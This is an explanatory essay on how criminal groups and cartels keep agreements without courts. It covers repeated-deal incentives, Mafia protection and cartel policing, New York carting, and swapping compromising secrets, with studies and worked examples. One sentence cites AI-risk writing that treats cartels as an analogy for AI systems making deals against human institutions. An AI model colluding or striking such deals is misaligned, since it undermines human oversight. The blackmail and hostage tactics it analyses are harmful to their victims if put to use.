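# How criminal organizations and illegal cartels enforce agreements outside the law

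## What can hold an agreement together when no court will enforce it?

Criminal organizations and illegal cartels depend on agreements that no court will enforce. Mafia families divide up territory, prison gangs lend money, drug traffickers sell on credit, and competing manufacturers agree to keep prices high. Many members still keep their word, and some of these arrangements have lasted for generations. Economists, sociologists and criminologists have studied why for several decades.

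A drug sale on credit shows most of the difficulty of enforcing an illegal agreement. A wholesaler gives a street dealer amphetamine that the dealer can sell for $5,000, and agrees to wait two weeks for the wholesale price of $2,000, an arrangement dealers call "fronting". When the two weeks are up, the dealer can refuse to pay. A brewery that supplied a bar on the same terms would have a signed invoice, and could sue, ask a court to freeze the bar's account, or sell the debt to a collection agency. The drug wholesaler can do none of this, and complaining to the police would mean admitting to a crime.

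The lack of a court also hurts the honest dealer. Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company can borrow because lenders who can sue it will believe its promise to repay. A dealer who intends to pay can't offer a wholesaler that assurance, so a cautious wholesaler may refuse the deal.

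Drug dealers still sell to one another on credit, even though no court will enforce the debts. *Credit and Trust* (Moeller and Sandberg, 2015) draws on interviews with 68 dealers in Norwegian prisons, about two thirds of them from the middle of the distribution chain. The dealers were generally wary of giving or taking drugs on credit, but the practice was common, mainly because it moved the drugs faster. Prisoners may not be typical of all dealers. Still, wholesalers would be unlikely to keep lending if borrowers never paid, so something other than the law must be getting many of these debts paid.

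### The value of the next deal

An agreement can hold without a court if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would lose them more than they would gain. A dealer may keep a deal with a supplier, for example, because he wants another package. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) described agreements in which no outsider looks for violations, assesses damages or imposes penalties. Each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Telser applied the idea both to a buyer and a seller and to groups of sellers who might collude.

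A little algebra gives the amount of future that is enough. Let T be what a party gets in the round in which it cheats, R what it gets in each round while both sides cooperate, and P what it gets in each round after cooperation has ended, with T larger than R and R larger than P. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next round of dealing relative to this one. Suppose that a cheated partner never deals with the cheat again. Then a party that always cooperates can expect

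R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and a party that cheats now can expect

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the drug sale, a dealer keeps R = 3 thousand dollars by paying the supplier and T = 5 thousand by not paying. Suppose the dealer could still make P = 1 thousand every two weeks without a supplier who gives credit. The condition is then δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. A dealer who cheats gains an extra $2,000 once but loses $2,000 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.5 those later losses are worth exactly $2,000 today.

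The economist Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, compares this to an "efficiency wage", meaning pay generous enough that a worker would hate to lose the job. The comparison suggests that a wholesaler can keep an unreliable dealer honest by giving up part of the profit. If the wholesale price falls from $2,000 to $1,000, R rises to 4 and the dealer needs a discount factor of only 0.25. Schelling suggested starting instead with bargains so small that each side can test the other while risking little, and Moeller and Sandberg found dealers using credit to build trust.

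People above the threshold can cooperate, but the condition does not predict that they will. A wholesaler who expects not to be paid will not front the package, however patient the dealer is. The condition also applies only if there is always a chance of another deal. If both sides know which deal will be the last, the dealer has no reason to pay for that package, so the wholesaler will not front it. The dealer then has no reason to pay for the one before it either.

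Criminals seldom know which deal will be their last, but they know it may come soon. A model can account for this by multiplying the discount factor by the chance that the partnership survives to the next round without an arrest or a death. Dixit (2007), in the lecture slides *Economic Governance 2*, does the equivalent by building the chance of survival into the discount rate. A patient pair with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above the threshold of 0.5 if the partnership is certain to survive. If the chance of survival is one half, the product is 0.45 and each does better to cheat.

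The risk that arrest or death will end a partnership before the next deal depends on how far apart the deals are. At a risk of 5 percent a month, a partnership has about a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. Suppose two traffickers share one large shipment a year and, leaving that risk aside, value next year's at 0.9 of this year's. Once the risk is included, the figure falls to 0.49, just too low to keep them from cheating. If they dealt every month with payoffs in the same proportions, it would be about 0.94. Danger therefore does most harm to agreements about large, infrequent deals. Because partners act on the risk they expect, even a rumor of indictments may be enough to set them cheating each other.

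### Punishment by an enforcer

Partners who care little about the future, or who will never meet again, can rely instead on a third-party enforcer, someone outside the deal who punishes whichever side breaks it. If a dealer gains $2,000 by not paying and the enforcer catches and fines half of those who cheat, the average penalty is half the fine, so the fine must be at least $4,000 to remove the gain from cheating. If the enforcer caught only one cheat in ten, the fine would have to be at least $20,000. Because this calculation does not depend on future deals, an enforcer can make even strangers keep a bargain.

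A street dealer may not have $4,000, but violence can punish even people who have no savings.

Fines and the prospect of future business can also work together to deter cheating. If a pair's discount factor is 0.4 after allowing for the risk of arrest and death, the business the dealer would lose by cheating is worth about 1.33, less than the 2 gained. The average penalty then needs to cover only the remaining 0.67. With a half chance of detection, a fine of about 1.33 is enough, a third of what strangers would need. Dixit's condition for an honest trader also adds the punishment to the lost future income and compares the total with the gain from cheating.

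Field studies do not support the idea that a harsher punishment is always at least as good as a milder one, though this arithmetic implies it and many theoretical models reach the same conclusion. Dixit, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that share fisheries and other common resources, reports that successful groups begin with a mild reminder and a chance to make amends, and raise the penalty only if that fails. Those were mostly lawful communities, and gangs may not behave like them. But the simple model ignores honest mistakes, and killing members over misunderstandings would soon leave a group with too few people.

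The enforcer also needs a reason to stay honest, because he can take a bribe from the cheat and the victim can hardly sue him. Dixit argues that the fee must be large enough for the enforcer to value future fees more than a bribe today, but small enough to leave customers a reason to stay honest. Telser's definition of a self-enforcing agreement excludes outsiders, but this arrangement is still self-enforcing in a wider sense, because nobody compels the enforcer either.

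### The main devices and their limits

Groups outside the law usually combine several devices. When partners expect to deal with each other again, cheating puts their future income at risk. Reputation adds to that risk, since a dealer who cheats one wholesaler may also lose business with others who hear about it. A third-party enforcer, such as a mafioso who guarantees a sale for a commission, punishes the side that cheats. A hostage is anything of value that a party puts at risk to guarantee its promise, such as a relative, money or a damaging secret. Kinship helps because related partners cannot easily walk away from one another, and their relatives have their own reasons to keep the peace. Written rules define cheating and set the penalty in advance, so that members can act together against an offender.

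Several of these are ways of making a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because they can see why the promiser would keep it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes such commitments from credible threats. Partners exchange commitments to protect a relationship, whereas one side makes a threat to gain an advantage over the other. For example, a son who lives in a partner's house may be there as a guarantee or as a kidnap victim, depending on whether his father agreed to it.

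A hostage fails to secure an agreement if the holder misjudges how much the other party values the hostage. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as security for a bargain with John. John used the delay to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William. He may also have overestimated his own willingness to kill the boy, because he could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

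Reputation has a different weakness because it depends on gossip. The others must learn who cheated, and then each must give up profitable business with the cheat on somebody else's behalf. A group can threaten to punish members who refuse to join in, but people are often reluctant to do so. Dixit mentions Princeton University's honor code, under which a student who fails to report cheating also breaks the code. In surveys, more than 60 percent of respondents said they would not turn in a friend.

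Honesty is harder to sustain in larger groups. In one of Dixit's models, traders sit around a circle, meet their neighbors more often than distant people, and hear less about a case of cheating the farther they are from the victim. Up to a critical size, everyone is honest with everyone. In a larger circle, people are honest only with those within a certain distance. For plausible values, this distance is shorter than it was at the critical size, because some of the people a cheat will meet later no longer hear the news.

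### What is harder for criminals

All of this applies to any trade without courts, and lawful merchants have often managed well without them. Criminals start from a worse position. They must keep their business secret, so a dealer cannot advertise a good payment record, and wholesalers who circulate a list of bad debtors are creating evidence that a prosecutor could use. Their partners are practiced liars, and at street level sellers routinely cheat strangers, according to *Drug Market Criminology*, a review of research on drug markets. Criminal careers are also short, which lowers the discount factor, as described above.

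The last handicap, and perhaps the worst, is that a partner can inform. A dealer who owes $2,000 may escape the debt by tipping off the police about the creditor, which raises the gain from cheating. The risk of informing also makes punishment dangerous, since a debtor whose arm has been broken has a new reason to talk. A bar that owes money to a brewery has no such option. The threat of informing can occasionally help an agreement, when each side knows enough to ruin the other and both stay quiet, but one arrest can upset that balance.

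### Outlaws, firms and states

These handicaps affect some parties to unenforceable agreements more than others. Mafias, pirates, prison gangs and drug traffickers are themselves outside the law, so they can seldom turn to a court about anything. They face all the difficulties just described, and they can use violence.

Firms that fix prices are otherwise lawful businesses, so they can still go to court over ordinary matters such as a dispute with a supplier. Their managers rarely use violence to enforce the price-fixing agreement. The usual penalty for cheating is commercial, typically a period of low prices that hurts every member. However, according to *The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas, 2001), the American Mafia used to maintain and enforce cartels in several industries, which gave otherwise ordinary firms access to criminal methods of enforcement.

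Sovereign states can make a lawful agreement and still have nobody to enforce it. The members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, publicly agree on quotas that limit how much oil each may produce, but no court will make a member cut its output. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009), a book chapter with the same title as the earlier article, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when it is against his interest. The rulers of OPEC countries may follow that advice when deciding whether to keep to their quotas.

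Writers on AI risk are interested in criminal organizations and illegal cartels as a human comparison for AI systems that might make deals against human institutions. Essays such as *Factors of extortion scenarios* already discuss what would make an advanced AI system's commitments believable.

The word "cartel" has two meanings here. A price-fixing cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree on prices, output or customers. A drug cartel is a large drug-trafficking organization, and it need not fix prices. Skaperdas uses the word both ways within a few pages, for the industrial cartels that the Mafia policed and for the cocaine traffickers of Medellín and Cali in Colombia. The Medellín and Cali groups were not in a price-fixing cartel with each other. When Colombian special forces hunted Pablo Escobar, the leader of the Medellín group, the Cali group secretly paid for the hunt.

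## How does the Sicilian Mafia enforce other people's deals?

The Sicilian Mafia is a loose federation of independent groups, called families, that grew up in the 19th century, mainly in the west of the island. The sociologist Gambetta (1993) argued in *Sicilian Mafia* that its business is private protection. In his view, landowners, traders and smugglers pay a mafioso to keep them safe and to enforce their deals as a third party, in place of the state. Gambetta drew much of his evidence from the work of the judge Giovanni Falcone and his colleagues in the 1980s, and from the confessions of eight mafiosi.

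### A sale between people who distrust each other

In *Mafia*, Gambetta (2000) illustrates the theory with a Neapolitan coachman's complaint from 1863 about a horse sale. A member of the Camorra, the Mafia's counterpart in Naples, used to watch over the local horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. After the Camorra member went to jail, the coachman had to buy without him and got a horse that slipped on slopes and crashed into a flock of sheep.

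Trade of this kind can fail even when both sides would gain from it. Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 lire to the buyer and 70 to its owner, and a lame one is worth only 20 to the buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and who thinks half the horses for sale are lame, will pay at most 60. No owner of a sound horse will sell at that price, so only lame horses stay on the market. If a guarantor the buyer trusts vouches for a sound horse, it can sell for 85. Each side then gains 15, so each could pay the guarantor 5 and still be 10 better off.

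The buyer pays the mafioso for protection against being sold a bad horse, and the seller pays so that the buyer will believe him. Where several sellers compete, the seller is probably also paying for the mafioso to send the customer to him instead of to a rival. The mafioso can also guarantee that the buyer will pay, since mafiosi sell debt collection too.

The coachman did not explain how the guarantor kept sellers honest, but Gambetta presumes that they feared his reputation for toughness. If a seller passes off a lame horse anyway, the guarantor has to act, because buyers will stop tipping him if his guarantee is worthless. The same concern for future fees discourages him from taking bribes, at least when the buyer is a regular customer.

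A mafioso seldom needs to hurt anyone, because a reputation for violence can be enough to deter cheats. Bandiera (2002), in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*, quotes a former Sicilian estate manager who stopped losing cattle to thieves when he hired a mafioso as a guard. The guard received a yearly salary but inspected the farm only occasionally, after letting people know that he was watching over it. Field guards who were believed to have committed one or two murders could charge more.

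Heavy violence can damage the business by driving people to seek revenge or go to the police. The mafioso Tommaso Buscetta decided to confess after the murder of half his family.

### The profit in distrust

The coachman also fondly recalled that his protector once helped him sell a blind horse as a good one, so the guarantee did not cover everybody. The victim may have been a passing buyer who would tip the protector only once, too little to make honest treatment worthwhile. Gambetta also suggests a subtler motive, which was to remind everyone what happens to people who buy without protection. A guarantor has no income where people trust each other, so he profits from occasionally creating a little distrust in the market.

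The mafioso also has more ordinary reasons to be selective. If he vouched for every seller, he would struggle to collect payment from them all and check all their sales. Buyers might also start to credit a good deal to the seller's honesty and do without the guarantor next time. So he sells trust to some sellers at the expense of others. A seller he doesn't vouch for gains little by offering better horses or lower prices, and does better to find another mafioso who will vouch for him or to become one himself.

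In the preface to *La mafia siciliana* (2020), the Spanish edition of his book, Gambetta adds that protection gives its buyers a reason to cheat people who lack it. It also removes the incentive to work out cheaper ways of cooperating, so traders who might have built a self-enforcing agreement never find out whether they could. People who object tend to emigrate or stay quiet, which leaves fewer opponents. Each person's choice is sensible, but together these choices have kept the arrangement going for well over a century.

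### Where the demand came from

Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who travelled through Sicily, described much of this in an 1876 study of what he called the industry of violence. He traced it to the abolition of feudalism, which began in 1812. The barons had kept private armies, and when their estates broke up, the armed men became independent and sold their services to whoever would pay. They had plenty of work. One historian whom Bandiera cites puts the number of large landowners at 2,000 in 1812 and 20,000 in 1860, and fewer than 350 policemen usually covered the whole island.

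Franchetti explains the supply of violent men, and the economist Bandiera adds an explanation of demand. When a landowner hires a guard, thieves move on to his neighbors. Each landowner therefore has reason to pay for protection, both to avoid thieves turned away by other people's guards and to outbid neighbors who would like him left unprotected.

Her model makes the second reason precise. Land yields a total income Y, split equally among n owners. Thieves take everything from an unprotected owner, and the mafia can save at most a share π of the total. Owners offer payments that depend on who else gets protection, and the mafia picks the most profitable combination. It earns

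(n − 1)(1 − π)Y if n is less than 1 / (1 − π), and πY if n is larger.

Suppose two owners have equal shares of land that yields 100, and the mafia can save 80 of that from thieves. If only one owner had protection, he would keep his full 50. If both had it, thieves would still take 20 in total, leaving each owner with 40. Each owner would therefore pay 10 to have the other denied protection, and each must pay 10 to get it himself. With more owners, more people bid to exclude each one.

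| Owners | Income of each | Saved by each | Paid by each | Left to each | Mafia's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 80 |

With five owners in the model, the mafia collects the full value of the losses it prevents. The owners might all be better off if nobody hired guards, because thieves would probably not strip every farm bare if there were no protected estates to avoid. But no owner can risk being the only one without a guard. In a longer version of the model, the mafia also chooses how much to protect, and it always lets some theft continue because theft keeps up demand for protection.

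Bandiera tested the prediction on 70 western Sicilian towns, using an 1881 parliamentary survey. She scored mafia activity from 0 to 3 based on local prosecutors' reports, and used mayors' reports to determine how land was divided. Prosecutors reported clear or very strong activity in 28 of the 55 towns where small or medium holdings prevailed, and in 3 of the 15 dominated by large estates. Towns with divided land scored about 0.7 points higher, a sizeable difference on a four-point scale, but land division alone accounted for only 6 percent of the variation among towns. When she controlled for vineyards, her proxy for valuable crops, the estimate fell to about 0.6 and became less certain. She had no data on the number of bandits in each town.

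The rival explanation centers on valuable crops. In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson (2012) used the same inquiry to study 127 towns across the island, 44 of which had a mafia. Citrus growing was the most robust predictor of a mafia's presence, and no other crop or industry had a robust effect. Lemon groves needed walls, suitable soil and years to bear fruit, so few places could compete, and those that could made high profits. Citrus exports nearly quadrupled between 1850 and the early 1880s. Divided land still explained some of the pattern in the larger sample, but large plantations also explained it to a degree, which fits badly with Bandiera's account.

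Citrus can't fully explain where the mafia was present, either. The province of Messina grew the most citrus and had one of the lowest rates of mafia presence, while in Girgenti, a province of wheat and sulfur mines, 14 of 17 towns had a mafia. Dimico and colleagues allow for differences between provinces, so their result does not depend on that comparison, but something besides citrus must explain the difference between Messina and Girgenti. Their measure of mafia presence is also crude, because it records only whether an official named the mafia as a town's main form of crime. It misses towns where the mafia came second to cattle theft.

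Both studies support the idea that mafias grew where people had valuable property and no police to guard it. Neither can establish that the guards were honest, since a rich lemon grove attracts extortionists as well as thieves. In one of the earliest accounts of the Mafia at work, a Dr Galati complained in 1872 that violent men were trying to force him to sell his grove outside Palermo.

### Policing the cartels of lawful firms

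Mafiosi can enforce cartels as well as guarantee individual sales, such as that of a horse. According to *Conspiracy among the many* (Gambetta and Reuter, 1996), the main service that mafias sell to lawful industries in Sicily and the United States is enforcing agreements among independent firms to share a market. Bandiera notes that the Sicilian Mafia did this for millers near Palermo as early as 1876. Gambetta later interviewed traders in Palermo's flower, fish and produce markets and found that mafiosi helped them keep competitors out. But greed and sabotage easily upset these cartels, according to the summary of Gambetta's findings in *Mafia Emergence* (Schneider, 2016).

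The best figures concern the American Mafia's role in New York's garbage business. Shops and offices in the city had to hire private haulers, called carters. In *Regulating Rackets*, Reuter (1984) counted about 300 carting firms, most small family businesses, which had agreed not to take one another's customers. Any carter could have gained by undercutting a neighbor. A price-fixing cartel with so many firms would normally collapse quickly, but this one had lasted since at least the 1950s. A later section covers how firms catch cheats without a mafia.

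When two carters claimed the same customer, they took the dispute to their trade association's grievance committee, which included a member of the Mafia. The carter who had served the address first owned it. The loser had to give the customer back or, if that was impossible, hand over another of similar value or pay a fixed multiple of the monthly bill. After two carters learned to forge old ledger pages and scuff them to look worn, the committee asked for outside documents such as bills. The Mafia member probably favored his own associates when they were involved, but in most cases he had no stake, and the rulings seem to have been fairly objective. One informant had not heard of anyone refusing to comply in two decades.

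Carters trusted these property rights enough to pay heavily for them. When the city revoked New York Carting's license in 1979, the firm sold out for more than $10 million, although its trucks and other equipment were worth less than $1 million. Its customers would soon need a new hauler anyway, so a rival could have waited and signed them up for nothing. The buyers paid because they expected every other carter to respect the purchase.

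Reuter used such sales to estimate how much customers were overcharged. Carters paid about 40 times a customer's monthly bill, and he assumed, generously, that 10 times would be normal in a competitive market. The extra 30 months of billings, at $10 million a month for the whole industry, came to $300 million. A 12 percent return on that is $36 million a year, or 30 percent of what customers paid in 1980. *Something Smells Fishy* (Morelle 1998) reports that the Manhattan district attorney later estimated a similar share, $500 million in overcharges out of $1.5 billion a year.

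Such profits should have drawn in new firms, but the industry's reputation kept them away. When the Brooklyn district attorney set up an undercover carting company in 1972, it faced retaliation. Reuter observed that each prosecution gave the racketeers free publicity. Regulation also backfired when the city made carters register their customers. CNN Money's *Talk About Tough Competition* (1996) pointed out that the city was thereby keeping a record for the cartel of which customers belonged to which carter.

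Earlier cases had ended in light fines, and a Brooklyn association that a judge dissolved in the 1970s soon re-formed under another name. Indictments in 1995 named 17 people, 23 companies and four trade associations. The next year, a new law let the city refuse licenses to carters with criminal ties, limited contracts to two years and made it easier for customers to leave old ones. Unlike the fines, the law directly attacked the carters' ownership of customers, and Morelle credits it with bringing real competition to the industry.

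### Protection or extortion?

The carters gained from the arrangement and their customers paid for it. Gambetta and Reuter think this is common and that the owners of the firms under pressure often benefit most. Many other people who pay a mafioso get much less, and some get only his promise not to hurt them. Critics therefore object that protection nobody can refuse is just extortion.

Gambetta accepts much of this in his preface. He agrees that mafiosi sometimes force people to become clients, overcharge them and serve them badly, as monopolists do, but he denies that this makes the service fake. Clients may resent it, but they rarely call it useless, and they seek it out more often than outsiders think. He adds that he doesn't mean to praise mafiosi by calling the service real.

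The disagreement is partly about what to compare the payment with. A landowner in Bandiera's model buys willingly because he is better off paying than refusing while his neighbors pay, and someone making that comparison will call the payment a purchase. But he may still be worse off than he would be without the mafia, which is why others will call it a tax. Franchetti already thought it impossible to draw the line between the two, because giving in to violent men spares a person their hostility and may also win their friendship and its advantages.

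The other question is who creates the danger. *From Wild West to the Godfather* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2001) uses a model to show that a mafia with a monopoly always gains by preying on unprotected property, since that raises the demand for guards. Real protection and extortion then support each other, and evidence of one does not count against the other. Schneider, an anthropologist who has worked in Sicily since the 1960s, reports a harsher view from Caroline Humphrey, who studied Russian rackets in the 1990s. Humphrey accepts that people wanted protection, but regards the racket as a way of living off constant threats, with a drive to expand well beyond meeting that demand.

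Field evidence often shows that protection is both a real service and extortion. In Hong Kong, gangs helped their clients by slashing the tires of competing minibuses, but some of these clients also joined unions and demonstrated against extortion. Gambetta's theory still explains why people in such cases pay and keep paying. It is much weaker for estimating how many would choose to pay, and none of these studies provides that number.

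### A firm or a brotherhood?

Mafiosi also trade, steal and seek political power. They have delivered votes, and two mafioso cousins, the Salvos, held the concession to collect taxes for all of Sicily on very favorable terms. Schneider argues that such ties to parts of the state are intrinsic to a mafia, and that a theory based on the state's absence misses them. *Institutional Mistrust, Instrumental Trust, and the Privatization of Law* treats the mafia as a territorial ruler that imposes its own law to benefit its members and backers. Gambetta rejects the comparison with a state. Paolozzi (1992) quotes him as saying that Cosa Nostra, as members call the Sicilian Mafia, has no citizens and at most has clients.

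The criminologist Letizia Paoli argues in *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003) that no single business defines the Mafia. A man who joins Cosa Nostra goes through a ritual, takes on a new identity and owes his brothers a loyalty without fixed limits, whereas an employee sells only particular services. Paoli argues that a group bound in this way can be turned to almost any purpose, and that over its history the Mafia has pursued mutual aid, money and local power as well as selling protection.

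Defenders of the protection theory can accept most of her description. They can agree that brotherhood holds members together and still argue that outsiders pay for protection. Loyalty and strict internal codes also help maintain the reputation that the families share and sell. On the mafia's other activities, Gambetta compares talk of "the mafia's profits" from crime to adding an insurance company's earnings to those of every firm it insures. Anderson and Bandiera likewise set aside the private ventures of individual mafiosi, arguing that nobody at the center coordinates them.

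This reply makes the claim that protection is the Mafia's main business impossible to disprove, because any amount of trading or politics can be counted as a sideline. Gambetta's own emphasis has also shifted. His essay on the horse sale called enforcing monopolies the Mafia's most important activity. The theory explains how mafiosi enforce deals better than it defines what the Mafia is.

A mafioso who also trades on his own account has a stake in the disputes he is supposed to settle. In the late 1970s Sicily became a transit point for heroin bound for the United States, and many mafiosi invested in the trade. It offered many chances to skim and adulterate the goods, and the men who would normally have punished the cheats were now partners and rivals in the business. Gambetta conservatively estimates that 500 mafiosi died in the fighting of the early 1980s.

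## How do criminals find partners they can trust?

A burglar who needs a buyer for stolen jewelry may not know any, and he can't advertise for one. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta divides this into two problems. The burglar must find real criminals without exposing himself to the police, and then he must pick out the ones who will not cheat him. Solving the first problem can make the second harder, because good evidence that a man is a thief is also a reason to suspect that he will steal from his partners.

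### Signals that an impostor can't afford

Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated two New York Mafia families under the name Donnie Brasco, wrote that everybody on the street is suspicious of everybody else until they prove themselves. In *Criminal ISO other criminals*, a passage from the first chapter of his book, Gambetta explains that talk and dress prove very little, because a policeman can also offer to do business or put on dark glasses. A professional thief made the same point about criminal slang.

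A signal is believable if a real criminal would give it and an impostor wouldn't. Suppose passing as a criminal is worth 10 both to a burglar who wants a partner and to an undercover officer who wants an arrest. If the burden of giving a proof is 4 for the burglar and 15 for the officer, only the burglar will offer it. If the burden is 8 for each, both will offer it and the proof is useless, however unpleasant it is. The first proof also becomes useless if the police find a way to reduce the officer's burden from 15 to 8.

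A prison record is good evidence that a potential partner is not an undercover officer. A burglar who has already served his sentence can easily mention it, while few officers would spend three years in a cell to prepare for a case. The police can fake a record with less effort by planting a file. That may fool a stranger, but probably not someone who was in the same prison and asks who ran the card games. Even a genuine record is weak evidence of honesty, and a former prisoner may have been released early because he agreed to inform.

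A gang can test whether a newcomer is working for the police by asking him to commit a crime. If police rules forbid officers to commit serious crimes, a more serious crime is a more convincing test. But the police can stage a burglary with a cooperative homeowner, and an informer who isn't an officer may be willing to commit a real one. The test also puts off good candidates, because a careful burglar has reason to refuse a pointless risk. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the newcomer is a policeman.

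A gang can also learn from a mutual acquaintance whether a newcomer pays his debts. People believe the acquaintance because he will suffer if he is wrong, and a mafioso who brings in a policeman can expect to suffer badly. But he may be mistaken, or he may be an informer himself. The risk of a mistake also grows with each introduction in a chain. If each person is right nine times in ten, a recommendation that depends on three people is right only about 73 percent of the time. FBI agent Joseph Pistone got into the Colombo family and later the Bonanno family, so the usual checks can fail more than once.

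An undercover police officer could get a gang tattoo, since it takes only an afternoon and some pain. A tattoo is therefore believable evidence of gang membership only if members punish people who wear it without permission, or if it is so conspicuous that the wearer gives up any hope of an ordinary job. Such a tattoo also helps the police identify real members.

### Secrets as hostages

These signals are better at exposing policemen than at stopping a real criminal from running off with the money. Schelling suggested a remedy in a story about a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner promises not to talk, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. The prisoner can make his promise believable by confessing to something that would ruin him if it became known or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing such a thing in front of the kidnapper, so that each knows something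 damaging about the other.

*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) extends this to criminals, corrupt politicians and adulterers. Partners show each other evidence of their wrongdoing, and anyone who cheats risks exposure. The police or a spouse then punish the cheat without knowing that they are enforcing a private bargain. The evidence serves the same purpose as a hostage relative but is easier to hide and store. It also avoids the mistake King Stephen made with John Marshal's son, because exposure hurts the person who made the promise. The method can work between people who will meet only once, without a mafioso to oversee it.

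Criminals can use the threat of informing to keep a partner honest only if the authorities act on tips but would be unlikely to discover the offense by themselves. Suppose a burglar faces a penalty of 10 if convicted. If the police would never catch him unaided but always act on a tip, his partner can raise his expected penalty from 0 to 10 by informing. If the police already have an 80 percent chance of catching him, his expected penalty is 8, and informing adds only 2. Offenses that the police rarely look for but that are punished severely after a complaint are therefore useful to criminals who want to hold one another to an agreement.

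Incriminating secrets are useless as a guarantee when the law can't reach the partner they incriminate, so criminals may go back to human hostages. Giacomo Lauro, a witness for the Italian state, testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers used to send family members to Europe, where their lives guaranteed the suppliers' promises. The Calabrian mafia sent hostages to Colombia in return.

### Testing the idea on students

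Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the exchange of secrets on 186 students at the University of Bologna. Two players each decided whether to enter a joint venture, such as a robbery. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both went in, a coin toss decided who held the proceeds. That player could share them, in which case each received €6.50, or keep them, in which case he or she received €8.50 and the other lost €1.

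A selfish player who expects the other to be selfish compares €4.50 for staying out with

0.5 × 8.50 + 0.5 × (−1) = €3.75

for going in, and stays out. Players changed partners at random every round, so they had no future business to protect.

After eight rounds, the experimenters labeled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". The hawk label served as the damaging secret. For nine more rounds a computer showed each player's label to the partner, and for another nine the players decided whether to show it. In some sessions a player could also pay €0.50 after the venture to fine a partner €4 if the partner's hawk label was visible. Nobody could fine a dove. As in mutually assured destruction, two hawks who knew each other's labels could each choose to impose the fine only if the other did too.

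The fine makes honesty worthwhile if it is likely enough. When a cheated partner imposes it with probability v, a hawk who holds the proceeds does better to share if

6.50 > 8.50 − 4v, or v > 0.5.

A victim must pay €0.50 to impose the fine and gets nothing back, so a purely selfish victim wouldn't impose it. The threat works only if hawks expect most other hawks to pay for revenge.

Without fines, hawks mostly tried to cheat each other. When fines were possible and the computer revealed the labels, hawks cooperated with each other significantly more, though still less than doves did. Pairs of hawks who both chose to reveal their labels cooperated even more, at about the same rate as pairs of doves (the difference was not statistically significant). Labels did not make hawks more cooperative when there was no fine, so a sense of belonging to the same group can't explain the increase.

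But most hawks kept their labels hidden. Gambetta and Przepiorka had expected the possibility of a fine to encourage hawks to reveal themselves, but it discouraged them. The very cooperative pairs were therefore a small, self-selected group. The experiment is good evidence that an exchange of secrets can support cooperation among people who understand it, but much weaker evidence that many people would think of it. The "crime" was also only a record of play in a game, and the fine arrived whenever a player asked for it, whereas real police may ignore a tip or arrest the person who brings it.

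Evidence from real criminals points in the same direction. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes a study of two mafia-like organizations by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese, who treated family ties and members' knowledge of each other's violent acts as possible sources of trust. The study is closer to criminals' lives than a laboratory experiment can be, but cause and effect are harder to separate, because men who already trust each other are more likely to talk about a beating or carry one out together.

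### When only one side has a secret

Some groups collect secrets from recruits and give none in return. Criminal and political organizations have asked recruits to confess to a crime or commit one, partly to hold evidence against them. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, has asked new members for a highly embarrassing secret.

Suppose a recruit gives his boss evidence of a burglary that could send the recruit to prison for five years. The boss can now trust the recruit, who has a strong reason to keep his promises, but the boss has no new reason to keep his own. He can blackmail the recruit for a share of his earnings, and do it again next month, because payment does not destroy the evidence. If the recruit held similar evidence against the boss, he could threaten him in return. Recruits who expect blackmail will join only if membership is worth a great deal to them.

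The students in Bologna seem to have recognized this danger. A dove could fine a visible hawk even if the hawk had shared the proceeds, which would leave the hawk with €2.50 instead of the €4.50 he could get by staying out. Hawks who met doves with this power mostly stayed out.

Even a fair exchange of secrets is hard to start, because nobody wants to confess first. It may help to start with minor secrets, following Schelling's advice to begin with small bargains. Partners can also do something compromising together, so that neither has to go first. Varese and two colleagues reported in 2018 that Chinese businessmen bond by visiting prostitutes together. This is illegal in China, and their wives could find out.

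Secrets are also hard to give back. When a deal is over, a partner can return a hostage, but he can't prove that he has kept no copy of a recording. The bond created by shared secrets can also break suddenly. Noel Biderman, the head of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, advised adulterers to choose someone who was taking the same risk. Hackers later published the subscribers' details, and once an affair is public, the threat of revealing it can no longer hold a couple together. Between criminals, the bond is more likely to break because one of them is arrested and offered leniency.

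### Ratings among strangers

Online criminals can rarely use these methods, because they often don't know whom they are dealing with. Lusthaus (2012) pointed out in *Trust in the World of Cybercrime* that anonymity makes it hard to judge a partner and to retaliate against one who cheats.

Anonymity allows sellers to advertise. Cryptomarkets are websites that people reach through software that hides their identity and location. Sellers list drugs there with photographs and prices and send them by post, and customers then rate the sellers in public. These ratings are of little use to the police because they are attached to false names. They also spread news of cheating with less effort than gossip does, and customers can avoid a bad seller without organizing a boycott.

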